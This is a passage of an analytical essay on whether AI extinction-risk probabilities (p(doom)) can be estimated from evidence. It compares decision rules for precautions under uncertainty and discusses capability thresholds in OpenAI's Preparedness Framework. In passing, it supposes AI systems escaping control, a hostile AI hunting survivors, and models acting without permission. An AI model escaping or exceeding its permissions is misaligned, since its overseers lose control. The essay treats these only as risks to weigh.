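5. An accurate report therefore ends at the last step that evidence supports.

Suppose extinction requires all of the measured steps, their joint probability is 6 per cent, and nobody knows the probability u that extinction follows once they have all happened. The total is 0.06u. A guess of 50 per cent for u gives a total of 3 per cent, and a guess of 5 per cent gives 0.3 per cent. Anyone who wants a total of 1 per cent can get it by setting u to one in six, and that total will look as well measured as the other two.

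Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, claims that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, assume it's an expert estimate. Shendruk complains that the figure sounds scientific, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that people trust quantified risks more than qualitative ones. None of them tested how readers understood Hubinger's figure, which he had prefaced with "I personally think". But CBS News left those words out of its headline, so it's reasonable to worry that readers would mistake the figure for an expert estimate.

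Manski adds an ethical reason for stopping. He argues that scientists who want people to trust what they claim to know should be honest about what they don't know. He lists "wishful extrapolation", or extending a result by untenable assumptions, among the ways researchers overstate their certainty.

The second step of the argument is too strong. People know relevant things about how a disaster might lead to extinction, even though nobody has run trials of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, finds literal extinction hard to imagine because humans are resourceful and live all over the globe. One could answer that a hostile AI system, unlike a virus, could search for survivors. These points can reasonably change a person's credence, but they don't require people with different models to agree on any narrow range for u.

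The conclusion also goes too far, because the evidence in this example supports an upper limit of 6 per cent on the total. The argument does establish that the author shouldn't present a single total as a finding.

### A paper without a number

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published on 8 October 2026, map several routes to disaster and decline to "estimate a numerical probability of extinction". The routes begin with misaligned AI systems, harmful use, failures inside organizations or competition between developers. They end in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. If E is any of these three outcomes and C is a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, then

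P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E and not C),

where Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes given the catastrophe. The last term covers outcomes without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control. The paper gives no value for any of the terms.

*Can the Probability of Human Extinction Be Identified from Evidence?* offers several reasons for not giving a total, some better than others. One is that nobody can run an experiment with human extinction as its endpoint, but the same is true of large asteroid impacts, and astronomers still estimate how often those happen. Another is that a society's failure to recover within some period doesn't prove that it never will. This is a real obstacle to estimating the probability of collapse or disempowerment, but not of extinction by a stated date.

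The best reason for stopping without a total is that recovery rates from local incidents or simulations don't directly estimate Q. Exercises in containment and recovery don't either, because they can't show how people would cope with a catastrophe that affects every country.

The Sienickis accept that a total "can be informative" if its time horizon, endpoint, evidence and assumptions about deployment are clear. They stop without one themselves, but they don't argue that everyone has to. Their paper also contains dozens of formulas, including one for a risk score between 0 and 1. They repeatedly acknowledge that these formulas have no units or calibration, but a hasty reader could still take them for measurements, the same mistake people make with p(doom).

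Partial results can mislead too, as the paper's point about recovery shows. Imagine 1,000 possible futures. A catastrophe occurs in 100 of them, and people avoid all three terminal outcomes in 90 of those 100. A new safeguard prevents 60 of the 90 recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the 10 others. That leaves 38 catastrophes, with recovery in 30 of them, so the recovery rate, Q, falls from 90 to 79 per cent. A report that gave only this rate would make the safeguard look harmful, even though it reduced the number of futures that end in a terminal outcome after a catastrophe from 10 to 8.

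### Credences and findings

One objection to stopping without a total is that coherent people have a credence in extinction whether or not they publish it. If someone's credences break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell her bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, if she gives extinction 10 per cent and survival 95 per cent, she should be willing to pay $1.05 for two tickets that together always pay $1.

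But credences of 10 and 90 per cent pass this test, and so do 1 and 99, because coherence only requires that her numbers fit together. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) make a similar point about missing data. They note that Bayesian methods require a prior over the possible explanations, and they think researchers often have "little credible basis to choose" one. A credence is a fact about the person who holds it, so she can have one without having a finding to report.

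A more persuasive objection is that it is more honest to state a guess and label it as one than to conceal it. Marcus quotes a talk by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, who said she had put the overall probability of doom at 19 per cent that morning. She told the audience not to listen to the number very much, because she might change it the next day. Anyone who heard the whole remark would have known that the number was a guess.

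This objection is right, and it limits what the argument for stopping can justify. An author can leave the total out of her results and state her credence elsewhere, labelled as her own. She should specify the event, the date and the course of action she assumes, and the evidence that would change her mind. If she has only a rough idea, a range describes her credence better than a single number. News reports may still drop the label, as they did with Hubinger, but readers who check the original will find it.

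She can also decline to give a credence. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda did so in an interview, according to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies they matter more than they do. A commenter replied that it would be "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate when talking about the risk of AI takeover. Nanda's refusal was honest, because he gave his reasons and didn't pretend to have no opinion. But a company that planned around a 10 per cent risk and told regulators it had no estimate would be deceiving them.

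### What readers make of silence

People may also take a missing number to mean that there is no risk. *Red teaming existential risk from ai*, an older forum post, asks whether governments should divert public energy to "risks that are impossible to quantify accurately", and mentions that the base rate for human extinction is zero. The same habit exists in medicine. Manski describes how, when a trial shows no statistically significant difference between a new treatment and the standard one, the usual recommendation is to keep the standard treatment. The lack of a finding then favours whatever people are already doing, which with AI is building more capable systems.

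Marcus replies that this confuses what we can know with what is likely. "Just because we can't estimate something well doesn't mean it can't kill us," he writes, adding that nobody can really estimate the risk from synthetic biology either, which is no reason to skip precautions. He is more worried about catastrophes that kill perhaps 1 per cent of people than about extinction, so he isn't defending a high estimate, and his point doesn't show that the risk is large. It does mean that an author who stops without a total should write "0 to 100 per cent, no evidence" in the empty row, because a blank or a dash is easy to misread.

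Selective silence is harder to deal with. Suppose ten companies each estimate the risk from their own systems, five at 0.5 per cent and five at 20 per cent. If they publish only the estimates below 1 per cent and call the rest too uncertain, the public will see an average of 0.5 per cent instead of 10.25 per cent. Campaigners could create the opposite bias by publishing only the high figures. Authors can guard against both biases by deciding, before they calculate a total, what evidence it needs, and by applying the same standard to reassuring and alarming results. Huang's 0 per cent and Hubinger's 10 per cent both fail that standard if presented as findings.

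A total given in words needs the same support as a number would. *The Problem*, a statement by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no percentage in its central claim, but it says that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". On an ordinary reading, that puts the probability of extinction above one half if such AI is built. A company that calls the risk "negligible" is also giving a total.

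### A precaution that costs 1 per cent

Another objection is that every decision implies a number. A government that rejects a safeguard must think the risk is small, so it might as well say how small. To see how much a decision reveals, suppose a precaution costs a share c of everything at stake and cuts the extinction risk p by a fraction r. Without it, the expected loss is p. With it, the expected loss is c + (1 − r)p. The precaution therefore pays if

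p > c/r.

A precaution that halves the risk of extinction but means giving up 1 per cent of the value extinction would destroy is worth taking if the risk is above 2 per cent. A government that adopts it may think the risk is 3 per cent or 90 per cent. If the same government rejects a precaution that also halves the risk but means giving up 10 per cent, it is acting as though the risk were below 20 per cent. Together the two decisions imply a range of 2 to 20 per cent only if the government is comparing expected losses.

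| Cost, as a share of what is at stake | Reduction in risk | Pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 1% | 1% | Never pays |

In a comment on Marcus's essay, Aryeh Englander, who was writing a doctoral thesis on estimating such risks, suggests starting from these thresholds. The first step is to work out which values of p(doom) would change a decision, and the second is to look for a plausible range. If every plausible value leads to the same choice, the analysis can stop. Otherwise, the next question is whether more research would be worth doing.

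Suppose an official thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.4 or 12 per cent. Her average is 6.2 per cent, so she adopts the precaution that costs 1 per cent and halves the risk. If research showed that the risk was really 0.4 per cent, she would drop the precaution, saving 1 and losing a benefit of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8. She gives that result a probability of one half, so the research is worth up to 0.4, or 40 per cent of what the precaution costs.

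The evidence doesn't settle whether the risk from AI is above 2 per cent, because the range it leaves open includes values on both sides. Expert opinion is also divided, with the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament giving 3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same difficulty with rules for protecting AI systems that might be sentient. People can't apply a rule based on a probability threshold with any confidence if they can't tell which side of the threshold a system is on.

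A reader of Hanania's essay *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks that 2 per cent and 17 per cent call for very similar policies. That is right for measures much cheaper than the precaution in the example. The measure in the first row of the table is worth its cost at both tournament medians, so the typical expert and the typical superforecaster could support it without settling their disagreement, though Huang, who puts the probability at zero, would still refuse to pay anything. The precaution in the example costs 1. It exactly breaks even at 2 per cent, but at 17 per cent it prevents an expected loss of 8.5.

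The reduction r can be easier to measure than the risk. If extinction requires an AI system to escape, and a safeguard halves the chance of escape without affecting what happens afterwards, it halves the total whatever u is, because u cancels out. Realistic exercises could then provide evidence about r without providing any about p. The calculation is wrong if extinction can happen without an escape, or if the safeguard stops only clumsy escapes that people would have contained anyway.

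A benefit stated in absolute terms, such as lives saved, can depend on the total risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reports a colleague's argument for founding an institute on AI safety. The colleague argued that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points, which is possible only if the risk is at least 0.1 per cent to begin with. If the institute instead removed a thousandth of a 1 per cent risk, it would save about 80,000 lives in expectation. Gowers says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but he joined the institute's advisory panel because the stakes are high and he wants more people to think about the problem.

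The threshold also depends on what counts as at stake. If counting future generations makes the loss a thousand times larger and the precaution costs the same, the threshold falls from 2 per cent to 0.002 per cent. Evidence about AI can't settle how much future people should count.

### Three rules and one table

Some decision rules don't need a probability. We can compare them by considering a government that can carry on, adopt the 1 per cent precaution, or join an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that wrongly refusing to sign such a treaty results in human extinction, while countries that wrongly halt lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind those that don't comply. The paper doesn't quantify these losses, so we assume here that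 a halt loses 15 per cent of what is at stake and removes the whole risk.

Before choosing a rule, a government can discard any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A precaution that costs 2 per cent and halves the risk is worse than the one that costs 1 per cent, whatever the risk is. Dominitz and Manski report near-universal agreement on this step, which requires no extinction probability. The table shows the expected losses, out of 100, for the three remaining options under two models, with risks of 0.2 per cent and 30 per cent.

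| Option | Loss if the risk is 0.2% | Loss if the risk is 30% | Expected loss with 5% credence in the high-risk model | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.2 | 30 | **1.7** | 30 | 15 |
| Precaution | 1.1 | 16 | 1.8 | 16 | **1** |
| Halt | 15 | 15 | 15 | **15** | 14.8 |

*Regret* is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available under the same model. If the risk is 30 per cent, carrying on loses 30 when a halt would have lost 15, so the regret is 15. The bold figures mark the choice under each rule. Carrying on has the smallest expected loss, a halt is the choice under the worst-case rule, and the precaution is the choice under the minimax-regret rule because its largest regret is smaller than any other option's.

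The expected-value rule needs a credence in the high-risk model, and the evidence doesn't supply one. In this table, the decision switches from carrying on to taking the precaution at a credence of about 6 per cent, where the total risk reaches 2 per cent. Publishing only the recommendation would therefore hide an arbitrary choice of credence, just as publishing a total would.

The worst-case rule compares only the worst loss for each option. It selects the halt because 15 is slightly less than 16, although the halt loses almost 14 more than the precaution if the risk is low. It would select the halt even if the high-risk model had a one in a million chance of being right. The result also depends on how much the halt reduces the risk. If other countries keep going and the risk falls only from 30 to 25 per cent, the halt's worst loss is 40 (15 + 25), and the rule selects the precaution.

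Minimax regret looks more balanced here, but it is sensitive to the highest risk in the table. If the risk under the high-risk model is above about 58 per cent instead of 30, the rule switches to favouring the halt. It also favours the halt if the risks range from 0 to 100 per cent. So although the rule doesn't require credences in the models, it depends on an upper limit that nobody has measured for AI.

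Adding an option nobody would take can also change which plan the rule selects. Suppose a fourth plan loses 30 if the risk is low and 1 if it is high. Its largest regret is 29.8, the worst of the four. But its loss of 1 is now the lowest in the high-risk column, which raises the precaution's largest regret to 15. The halt's remains 14.8, so the rule now selects the halt.

Dominitz and Manski accept that no rule is best in every situation, and they quote a statistics textbook that calls the cases where such a rule exists "rare and uninteresting". All three rules also need a list of possible states, and a table built from that list can't protect a government from a danger the list omits. The table can still show officials which assumption their choice depends on, if they publish the figures along with the rule.

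### Making guesses usable

Grace thinks it is a mistake to dismiss extinction estimates because they are subjective. She suggests turning such judgements into numbers that institutions already know how to use. A company can't go bankrupt often enough to reveal its bankruptcy rate, but investors study its situation and guess at the risk, and the market combines their guesses into a share price that official bodies take seriously. Even for a common disease, frequencies alone don't give a patient's exact chances, because no patient is exactly like the average person with that disease.

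She is right that institutions act on subjective probabilities all the time. But a bankruptcy forecast has two advantages over an extinction forecast: investors can check their methods because many companies fail, and people who guess badly lose money. A contract that pays out if everyone dies is worthless to its owner, so its price would be near zero whatever the risk.

A loan can get round the payment problem. An optimist lends a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist repays it in ten years if they are both still alive. At a 10 per cent extinction risk, and ignoring ordinary interest, a fair repayment is $111, because 90 per cent of $111 is about $100. The extra $11 adds only about 1.1 percentage points to the annual interest rate over ten years. The risk that the borrower defaults could easily affect the rate more.

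An official panel could instead adopt a number for planning, with published reasons and a date for revising it. This would help agencies make consistent choices, when otherwise one might prepare for a 10 per cent risk while another assumes zero. The procedure would make the number legitimate for planning, but the panel should say that it doesn't make the number more accurate.

### Asking which policy would be enough

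Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) too, although he thinks AI will probably kill everyone. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that the number doesn't specify what people do about AI, and that two people with the same number may have very different models. He adds that most people lack the calibration training that would make their answers meaningful. In practice, he says, people treat the number like an "astrological sign", as part of their identity, which makes it harder to think about the underlying questions.

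Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Suppose two people both say 10 per cent, but one thinks government inspections of AI companies would be enough and the other thinks only a worldwide halt would be. Their answers to his question would reveal this disagreement, which their probabilities alone would not. Two people who say 5 and 60 per cent might also find that they support the same treaty. One commenter similarly reports that an argument about free speech made no progress until he and his opponent discussed specific rules for social media and quickly agreed.

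Other commenters found the question unclear because it doesn't specify whose policy it means or whether several measures may count as one. "Prevent" also leaves a probability unstated, because a policy might reduce the risk to 10 per cent or 1 per cent without eliminating it. One reply compared the question to asking how to fix a door, where someone can say "replace the hinge" without adding the probability that this will work. A critic answered that predicting the future is much harder than fixing doors, and imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France within 50 years.

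The critic has a point, but asking people about a specific policy instead of a total answers most of the objection. They can name the policy, the body that would carry it out, the step towards extinction it would block, and how they would know if it was failing. If they have credences with and without the policy, they can give those too. Someone who proposes inspections, for example, then has to explain what inspectors would look for, and other people can test that explanation.

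### Acting on capability thresholds

AI companies already have rules that don't depend on an extinction probability. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm reaches the "Critical" level and also needs safeguards during development.

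A rule like this ties a precaution to a step that researchers can test. OpenAI doesn't need to know how likely a cyberattack is to cause extinction before it restricts a model that can carry one out. Someone who puts the extinction risk at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent can both accept the rule, since thousands of deaths are worth preventing whichever estimate is right.

The framework still depends on judgements about later steps. OpenAI decides, for its own products, where "High" begins and how much remaining risk counts as sufficiently low. A threshold can also take effect too late if a test misses an ability. And a model's abilities don't show what it is inclined to do, so one below the cyber threshold may still act without permission and one above it may behave well.

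Even telling which side of a threshold a model is on can be difficult. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. The randomized trial of laboratory novices was too small to show whether AI help raised or lowered their success rate. A larger trial could show this more clearly, because each additional novice adds an observed success or failure.
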